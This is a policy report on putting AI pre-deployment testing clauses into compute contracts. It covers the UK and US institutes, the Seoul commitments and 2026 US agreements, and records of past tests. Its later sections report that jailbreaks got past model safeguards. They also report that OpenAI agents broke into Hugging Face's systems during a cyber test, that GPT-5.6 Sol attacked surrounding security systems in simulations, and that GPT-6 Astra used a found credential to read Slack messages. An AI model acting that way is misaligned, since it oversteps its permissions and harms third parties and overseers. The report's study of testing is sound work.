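# Writing voluntary AI pre-deployment testing agreements into compute contracts

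## What is pre-deployment testing, and what is a compute contract?

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States test some of the most capable models this way, by invitation. The leading developers have signed voluntary testing agreements that give the institutes access to unreleased models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies also made public promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which cover outside evaluation among other things.

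Compute is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments own some of it, pay for some of it, and control land and electricity that developers need for more. A compute contract is a binding agreement to provide a developer with compute, or with the land and power for it. The contract could include a testing clause, which would require the developer to submit its models for pre-deployment testing. Whether such a clause would improve on developers' current voluntary promises depends partly on what the testing involves and partly on the legal consequences of breaking a promise to allow it.

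### The two institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on national security and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

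The American institute has had three names. After an executive order of October 2023, the Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a presidential order to drop the words "artificial intelligence", and the institute was called CAISSI by 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the full name in its title and lists the institute's tasks, which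 include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and says the centre has no permanent leader and that its officials now report informally to a White House office. Funding matters because a testing clause can oblige a developer to hand over a model but cannot supply people to test it. Even the better-funded British institute said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It said it chose models by their likely danger, using training compute as one rough guide.

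### What the testers do with a model

In the simplest form of access, testers send the model questions or tasks through the ordinary interface and read its responses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this black-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access lets testers inspect and alter all of the model's internals.

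The public version of a model is hard to test for danger because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If it declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester still doesn't know whether it could. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore calls for testers to also have a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and the ability to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes cyber tests in July 2026 with the developers' misuse filters off, which the institute could arrange because it was a "trusted testing partner".

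Testers also want documents and access to the developer's staff. Useful documents cover the training data, the settings in which the model will run, the safety measures around it, and the developer's own test results. Developers may disclose very little about those results. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The fullest disclosure would include complete reports and transcripts. The UK institute also asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the staff who know the model best. These staff can explain how to get the strongest performance out of the model, which an outsider might take weeks to discover.

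Outside testers often don't get weeks with a model before it is released. The UK's AI Security Institute has described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If the results are worrying, a standard round with some manual work takes another week or two, and the deepest round, in which full teams of experts try to draw out harmful behaviour, can take several weeks. To save time, the institute designs its tests and outlines its report before it receives the model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. By contrast, Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that more information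 or deeper access can make up for only some of the lost time, since testers need time to use either.

A developer could keep a bare promise of "access before release" by giving testers four days at a chat window, or a month with an unrestricted model and the developer's engineers on call. The quality of the testing depends mostly on these differences in access.

Both institutes test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. The UK institute has also examined whether models can act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, how models affect their users, and how well their safeguards resist attack.

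Developers are meant to receive the results before release, while they can still repair safeguards. When the US institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it planned to give them such feedback in collaboration with its UK counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Other parts of government also learn of the findings. In the United States, officials can take part in evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from more than ten agencies. The public sees the least of the results. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a selection, including a September 2026 report on unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The US institute has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

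The AI Safety Institute stated in 2024 that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that developers remained responsible for their releases. A company that promises to allow testing keeps that promise even if it releases a model after testers report problems. A testing clause, as defined above, would not change that unless its drafters added a duty to act on the findings.

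### How a state supplies compute

A state that owns a supercomputer can give a developer time on it, usually as a fixed number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The state runs the machine, so it can cut off access by closing the developer's account.

The state can also subsidise cloud credits, paying some or all of a developer's bill to a commercial provider that owns the chips. The state can stop paying, but it cannot cut off the developer's access itself, and a developer with money of its own may remain as an ordinary customer.

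In a lease of public land with power, the developer, or a data-centre company acting for it, builds on a site that the state owns and uses electricity that the state has helped to secure. Such a lease might run for decades, so a testing clause in it could cover many generations of models. The drawback is that ending the lease, the obvious sanction, would be far out of proportion to one missed test, and both sides would know it.

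### Memorandum, grant condition, contract

A promise to allow testing can appear in three kinds of legal instrument. English and American law agree on the broad differences between them, though the details vary. An instrument's label determines less about its legal effect than one might expect.

A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties plan to do, normally with wording to show that neither intends to create legal duties. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the American memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". Such a document falls short of a contract chiefly because the parties do not intend to be bound. The exchange a contract requires is arguably present, since the developer gives access and gets free expert feedback. But a court will generally not enforce the agreement if both sides have made plain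 that they do not want courts involved. A document titled "memorandum" can still be a contract if its contents show that the parties meant it as one.

A grant condition is a requirement that the state attaches to money or resources it gives for some purpose. A developer can decline the grant, but if it accepts, it must also accept the condition. The state's remedies mostly concern the grant itself. It can withhold what remains, end the award, and sometimes recover what it has already paid or bar the recipient from later awards. Lawyers disagree about whether a grant is also a contract, and the answer tends to depend on the wording. If both sides sign a grant agreement that they intend to be binding, and each promises something in return, the agreement may count as a compute contract even if it isn't called one.

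A contract requires an intention to be bound and an exchange of value (called consideration in common-law countries). In a compute contract, the state provides chips in return for money, testing, or both. Both parties have duties, so a developer can sue if its chips never arrive. If the developer breaks its promises, the state can claim compensation and, for a serious breach, end the contract. A court may also order a party to do what it promised, or forbid it from doing the opposite, but usually only when money would be a poor substitute.

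To put a dollar value on these differences, suppose a government promises a developer 1,000 chips for six months, and the developer promises to give the institute every new model two weeks before release. If each chip rents for $2 an hour on the open market, the full six months, or about 4,380 hours, is worth $8.76 million. After four months, the developer has used $5.84 million of chip time and releases a model that the institute has never seen.

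| Where the testing promise sits | Chips still to come ($2.92 million) | Chips already used ($5.84 million) | Anything further |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorandum, separate from the supply of chips | Developer keeps them | Nothing to repay | No legal liability; some loss of trust and reputation |
| A condition of a grant | State can withhold them | Repayable if the grant terms allow recovery | Possibly no further grants |
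| A testing clause in a contract | State can end the supply if the breach is serious enough, or if the contract makes it so | Nothing to repay unless the contract provides for it | Compensation for the state's loss, or a sum fixed in advance |

The contract is not always the harshest instrument. Compensation normally depends on the loss that the injured party can prove, and when a model is released untested, the state loses information, which is hard to price. If the state can prove only $50,000 of wasted staff time, the breach costs the developer $2.97 million under the contract, compared with up to $8.76 million under a grant with full recovery. A contract can close that gap by naming a sum in advance, which courts will enforce within limits. The table also leaves out the chance of a court order before the release, which a contract offers if the institute learns of the plan in time.

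### Three predictions

If a government put testing clauses into its compute contracts, the most direct prediction is hardening, meaning that breaking the promise to allow testing would have more serious consequences because legal duties and remedies would back it. In the example, an early release would create no legal liability under the memorandum but would cost the developer millions under the contract. Whether that would deter a developer depends on how much it expects to earn by releasing early.

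The second prediction is crowding out, in which introducing payment, penalties or control reduces willing cooperation. The present arrangements resemble what economists call a relational contract, an informal understanding that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship. Much of the useful help in testing would be hard to specify in a contract, such as an engineer volunteering that the model does far better with different tools. A developer that once gave such help freely might, under a contract, provide only what the contract lists.

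The remaining prediction is that testing would come to look optional for developers who take no public compute and so never sign. Developers now accept some testing without any legal duty, and this voluntary baseline is fairly wide. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American laboratories as participants in May 2026. If testing became a condition of using public chips, a company that buys its own might reasonably ask why it should continue to accept testing.

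All three predictions can be partly true, because they concern different behaviour and, in the last case, different companies. A developer might deliver every model two weeks early because the contract is too expensive to break, but its engineers might stop returning the testers' calls. Meanwhile, a rival with its own data centres might let its testing agreement lapse.

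## What do the 2024 agreements and the Seoul commitments oblige anyone to do?

A developer that let its testing agreement lapse would break no law. As far as the public texts show, no arrangement in the voluntary baseline gives a government a legal right to see a model before release, and several include no promise of pre-deployment testing. Signatories' commitments vary considerably, and the American part of the baseline changed three times in 2026. The arrangements contain a few terms that could be used in a testing clause, mostly about dates.

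### The American memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST issued a press release, but neither it nor the companies appear to have published the full text of either memorandum. The public therefore has little more than one sentence of substance, which is that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to major new models before and after their release. Most of the rest concerns joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

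This wording is loose. A framework for receiving access might be a standing promise to hand over every model, or just procedures for when the developer chooses to hand one over. The word "major" must exclude some releases, but nobody outside knows which. If a developer released a flagship model in January, and in April an update with the same name that was much better at finding flaws in software, the institute might consider the update a major new model and the developer might disagree. Without the full memorandum, an outsider can't tell whether either of them can decide the question.

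The same goes for most of what determines the quality of a test. The missing pages may or may not set out how long testers keep a model, whether they get a version without safeguards, which other agencies may learn the results, how long the memorandum lasts and how a party leaves it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the same sentence from the press release. It adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer.

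The legal status of the memoranda is clearer than their content. Jackson called them non-binding and contrasted them with SB-1047, a California bill that would have imposed penalties for violations and was then awaiting the governor's decision.

### The British memoranda

The British government has used the name "memorandum of understanding" for two different kinds of document. On 1 April 2024 it signed one with the US government about cooperation between the two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum. Nearly all the main points are things the institutes "intend to" do, such as develop a shared approach to evaluations, exchange staff, and share information as far as laws and contracts allow. They also planned at least one joint test of a "publicly accessible model", the only test the summary mentions. Anyone can already use such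 a model, so this is not a pre-deployment test. No developer signed the memorandum, so it could not oblige one to do anything. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a later agreement between the two governments, continues the partnership with more work on measurement, standards and staff exchanges.

The memoranda with developers date from 2025. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (UK government, 2025) on 13 February, the day before Kyle renamed the institute. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (UK government, 2025) followed on 21 July. Both texts are public in full and end by stating that the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

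These documents are mainly about using AI. The Anthropic memorandum covers public services, scientific research, start-ups and data on how people use AI at work. In the one paragraph about the institute, Anthropic and the government undertake to "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks. The paragraph does not mention unreleased models or a schedule for testing them.

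The OpenAI memorandum is longer and even more tentative about the institute. Each of its practical sections states a general aim in firm language but mentions specific steps only tentatively. For example, OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and mitigate risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute and setting up a new programme to share technical information. OpenAI could take none of the specific steps and still be acting within the memorandum.

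This document nonetheless comes closer than any other public text to putting compute and testing side by side. Its infrastructure section raises the possibility of OpenAI taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the British government eases planning and power supply for data centres, and its next section deals with the institute. Nothing connects the two, so OpenAI could join a Growth Zone without giving the institute anything further. But the memorandum is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so it would not prevent a compute contract from including a testing clause. The government also said in both documents that signing would not affect its future procurement decisions.

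The 2025 memoranda do not contain the terms of British testing. Both refer to a partnership with the institute that already existed, so neither created the testing. The British testing promise goes back at least to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

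### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are public and much more detailed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

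The signatories made eight commitments under three "outcomes". Commitments I to V fall under the first, that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Commitment VI falls under the second, accountability, and VII and VIII under the third, transparency to outsiders. Four of the eight refer to home governments.

| | What each company promises | Where home governments come in |
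|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Their evaluations are one example of outside results to consider, "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model comes to them | They give input on the thresholds, "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Nowhere |
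| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model | Nowhere |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above | Nowhere |
| VI | Assign people and resources to keep commitments I to V | Nowhere |
| VII | Report publicly on how it has carried out I to VI, apart from sensitive details | They receive more detailed information, "as appropriate" |
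| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks | They are one example of outsiders |

Under commitment I, companies firmly promise to assess risk before deployment, but they do not promise outside testing. The text says they "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations as appropriate, and it lists independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies that those governments approve as examples of who might carry them out. This recommendation covers evaluation results, not access to models. A company that never gave a government its model would have no government results to consider. It would arguably have kept commitment I, and commitment VIII would only require it to say that it had not given a government access.

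The definition of "home government" as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters further narrows the role of governments. Britain co-hosted the summit and had the best-funded institute, but its government was not the home government of any of the sixteen original signatories because none has its headquarters there. The British institute can take part under commitment I as an independent evaluator, or as a body that another government, such as that of the US, considers appropriate. It has no claim of its own to the "more detailed information" in commitment VII, although a company could treat it as a trusted actor.

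In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) asks what commitments I and VII together imply for sharing information while a model is still in training. The commitments alone can't settle this, because "as appropriate" qualifies both the assessment during training and the sharing with governments, and the company decides what is appropriate.

The opening paragraph, before the numbered list, contains a stronger promise of outside testing. In it, the companies affirmed their commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats. They did not qualify this with "as appropriate", but they also did not say who would do the external red-teaming or that it would happen before release.

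Commitment IV is the strongest of the eight. If safeguards can't keep a model's risks below the company's thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government highlighted this promise in its press release. But the company sets the thresholds, measures the model against them and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach to all three outcomes as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. This is sensible in a young field, but it also allows a company to change a commitment that it would otherwise break.

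### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on its earlier partnerships, which NIST said CAISI had "renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. So the memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 have changed. Outsiders also can't check which of the original terms remain.

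The public description of the purpose has changed. In 2024 the institute expected to study "safety risks" across a range of areas. In 2026 it described national security testing, and its aims included a clear view within government of "the state of international AI competition". It also said that testing can take place in classified environments, that evaluators can assess models after release as well as before, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers still decide what to do with the findings, since the 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements".

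The agreements were easy to rewrite because they bound nobody. NIST says they were drafted to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. That flexibility is useful because a contract with a detailed list of tests could be out of date within a year, and changing it would normally require both sides to agree and to bargain over the price. The disadvantage is that neither developers nor the public can be sure the next administration will want the same tests.

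The announcement also doesn't commit anyone to publishing results, so the institute broke no published term of these agreements when it stopped publishing its evaluations. In August 2026, Congress began asking why it had stopped, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May agreements, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework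 through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

The government's access lasts for "up to 30 days" and ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a model for two days would be within the terms. The release to partners can also be well before the public one. Anthropic took this route with its Mythos model in April 2026, offering it to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin no earlier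 than 2 August, and the framework would not guarantee it any more time during the two months between the releases. CBS News and others describe the window as up to 30 days before release, without distinguishing the release to partners from the public one.

Trump's order contains two disclaimers. First, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, though a term that a developer accepts in exchange for chips is arguably none of these. Second, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the United States. The framework is supposed to protect developers' trade secrets and guard against insiders at the agencies, but if an official leaked a model, the developer would need some other legal ground to sue.

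The wording makes participation voluntary, but it is less clear whether developers feel free to refuse. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. It predicts that taking part may prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", since a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Some support comes from the Congressional Research Service, which notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After seeing that, other developers may not regard an invitation from the NSA as entirely optional. Still, the Research Service says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

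The criteria concern only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also does not specify how it relates to the institute's own testing agreements. The lead agencies consult NIST through the commerce secretary, and NIST has no other role, although a month earlier the Commerce Department had described the institute as industry's primary point of contact on testing.

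The framework might answer some of these questions, but the administration has kept it private. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the administration finished it by the 1 August deadline and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is not classified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Developers that reviewed the draft may know what taking part involves, but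 smaller competitors and the public have only the order to rely on.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. Microsoft is therefore not a party to the Accord, although it has a testing agreement with the institute.

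The companies promised four layers of control, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026): internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports and see that problems get fixed.

The external layer does not cover the same thing as government testing. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes it at length: the auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do this properly without ever trying to get a dangerous answer out of the model. The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", but the quoted terms do not require any outsider to examine a model before its release, and they give no government institute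 a role. The Accord contains no penalties and, as NDTV Profit points out, does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told reporters that it tries to balance room for innovation with regulation. Others criticized its scope. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP adds that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Crowell & Moring said the White House had moved in the opposite direction from its June order. That seems right about who does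 the checking, since the order had government evaluators examine models, while under the Accord companies hire the evaluators themselves. The two differ little in legal force. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to put the four layers into law.

The Accord gained some deadlines on 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place). CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that the companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. For the board committee, the companies agreed only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting by the same day. The dates make it possible to tell whether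 a company is late, but they still attach no consequence to lateness.

### The arrangements compared

In the table, "not public" means that an unpublished text might contain the term. "None" means that the published text, or the official or press account of it, has no such term.

| Arrangement | Who is bound (none of it legally, except where noted) | What triggers a test | Depth of access | Time allowed | Publication | Exit | Penalty |
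|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | The two institutes | A plan for at least one joint exercise | A publicly accessible model | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, and later joiners | The company's view of what is appropriate | None | None for testers; the company assesses risk before deployment | Company reports on how it has carried them out, less sensitive details | Company may change its approach if it explains why | None |
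| US memoranda, August 2024 (since renegotiated) | OpenAI, Anthropic | A "major" new model | Not public | Not public | None | Not public | None |
| UK developer memoranda, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| US agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Not public | Safeguards often reduced or removed; classified testing possible | Not public | None announced | Not public | None announced |
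| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Agencies, which had a duty to design the framework; developers may join | The NSA director's designation of a model | Not public | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Framework unpublished, benchmarks classified | Not public; nobody has to join | None in the order; framework not public |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | None; an auditor assesses controls | None | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None; reports go to a board committee | None | None |

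### What a contract could borrow

To enforce a promise, a judge must be able to tell from the facts whether someone has kept it. The June order's terms on timing nearly meet that test. If a drafter copied the 30-day window but replaced "up to" with "at least", a judge could settle most timing disputes by comparing two dates. A developer that gave the government a model on 10 August and its trusted partners on 1 September would have allowed 22 days, which is within the order's terms but eight days short of the contract's minimum.

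The order also names an official to designate which models count. This is more precise than NIST's "major new models", which a drafter would have to define. But the developer would be agreeing to a classified threshold, and the drafter would need to widen the designation to cover biological and chemical risks.

The Accord's December dates would be the easiest terms to copy into a compute contract, because it is simple to check whether a company has an external auditor by 31 December. They would do little for pre-deployment testing unless the contract also required the auditor to test models.

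Commitment IV from Seoul is probably not ready to use in a contract, although it looks as if it is. A contract could make it a breach for a company to deploy a model that exceeds the company's own published thresholds, but the company would then have a reason to write looser ones. A drafter could fix the version in force at signing, but that would hold the company to science that may soon be out of date. The signatories wanted to avoid that problem when they reserved the right to change their approach.

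A drafter would have to rewrite the Seoul text's phrases about government involvement, and almost everything in the British memoranda, before they could serve as duties. "As appropriate" and "may include" leave the decision with the company. NIST's remark that developers frequently supply models with weakened safeguards is more useful, but it describes a practice, so a drafter would have to specify which versions the developer must hand over. No public text sets a minimum testing period, entitles testers to help from the developer's engineers, or covers what happens if a developer delivers late or wants to leave the agreement. A drafter would have to write those terms from scratch.

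## Have developers and governments kept to the voluntary arrangements?

Developers have repeatedly given the institutes models to test since mid-2024, often before release, even without agreed terms on timing or depth of access. Public accounts of these tests rarely include how long the testers had, and might omit a model that a developer refused to hand over. The British institute still tests models and publishes some of its results. In 2026, the American institute lost two directors and its permission to publish. Very little of this broke a published term, because the arrangements are not binding and the parties promised so little in them.

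### The tests of 2024

The British institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around June 2024, before US AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in August, and shared the results with US AISI. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that the institute probably had only the shallowest kind of access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic had also described its methods for getting answers without refusals as internal, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's argument relies on what Anthropic left out, so it could be wrong. If it is right, the testers may have learned more about the model's refusals than about its capabilities.

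The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they had access for a "limited period" and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. NIST's summary does not give the number of days.

Many of the upgraded model's results were close to those of models already on the market. It solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It did better at improving other AI models, averaging 57% against the best comparison model's 48%, on a scale where 100% is the best human result.

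Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks that US AISI tried worked, and the British institute routinely got past the safeguards with a mixture of public and private ones. Anthropic released the model after receiving these findings. This broke no promise, and the findings were not necessarily decisive, because other developers' models had the same weakness and a company can have further protections against misuse outside the model.

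The next model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they again had a "limited period" of access. Staff ran preliminary tests on a set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs, and ran everything again.

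Much of that work was necessary because OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. If they had the model for a week, two days of repairs would have taken up a considerable part of their testing time. The early version also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one, which can help testers.

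OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. The official accounts differ on one of the British results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 a success rate of 36% on tasks at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, while the technical report gives 46%. The best comparison model scored 46%, so o1 was either ten percentage points behind or level with it.

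The developers themselves published little about the test results in 2024. In its system card for o1, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests but said they were "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also acknowledged the joint test of the upgraded Sonnet. NIST published its summary of the Sonnet test 28 days after Anthropic released the model, and its summary of the o1 test 13 days after OpenAI's release. Neither summary included the British institute's findings on biology, which the institute chose not to publish.

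### What "more than 40 evaluations" counts

The American institute's figure of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 probably includes work other than pre-deployment tests. NIST gives the figure directly after a sentence that also covers assessments after release and "other research". The institute also evaluates Chinese models that anyone can download, and a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two of its reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST does not say whether the figure includes such evaluations, or how long the institute had access to each unreleased model.

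Measuring how well developers kept to their agreements requires knowing both how many models the institute tested before release and how many the developers should have submitted. Suppose 25 of the 40 evaluations took place before release. If developers released 30 major models in that period, the institute tested 83% of them in time. If significant updates also count, bringing the total to 100 releases, the rate falls to 25%. "Major" has no public definition, so a developer and a critic could each defend the figure they prefer.

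Anyone scoring companies on the Seoul commitments would face a similar difficulty. It is much easier to check whether and when a company published a safety framework than whether it took account of government evaluations "as appropriate". A company with thorough documents could therefore score well without ever giving an institute a model to test.

### The British tests of 2026

The British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best example of the voluntary system working as intended. The institute published an initial evaluation about a week after Anthropic offered the model to selected partners in April 2026, so it must have had access by roughly the time they did. Anthropic released a public version with extra safeguards in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An independent assessment was therefore available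 about two months before most people could use any version of the model.

The assessment was also more measured than Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview was not far ahead of other recent models on individual cyber tasks, but it stood out for its ability to link many tasks into a complete attack. The institute later ran the same kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network in two of ten attempts. A government institute with access to several developers' models can make such comparisons before release, which a developer can't easily do because its rivals don't share their unreleased models with it.

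The testing of GPT-6 Astra gives the clearest reason to want an outside tester. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, but also called it its most aligned model to date. One of OpenAI's tests drew on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cyber test. OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the simulations when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

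In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says the model received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, notes that Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, Astra found a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

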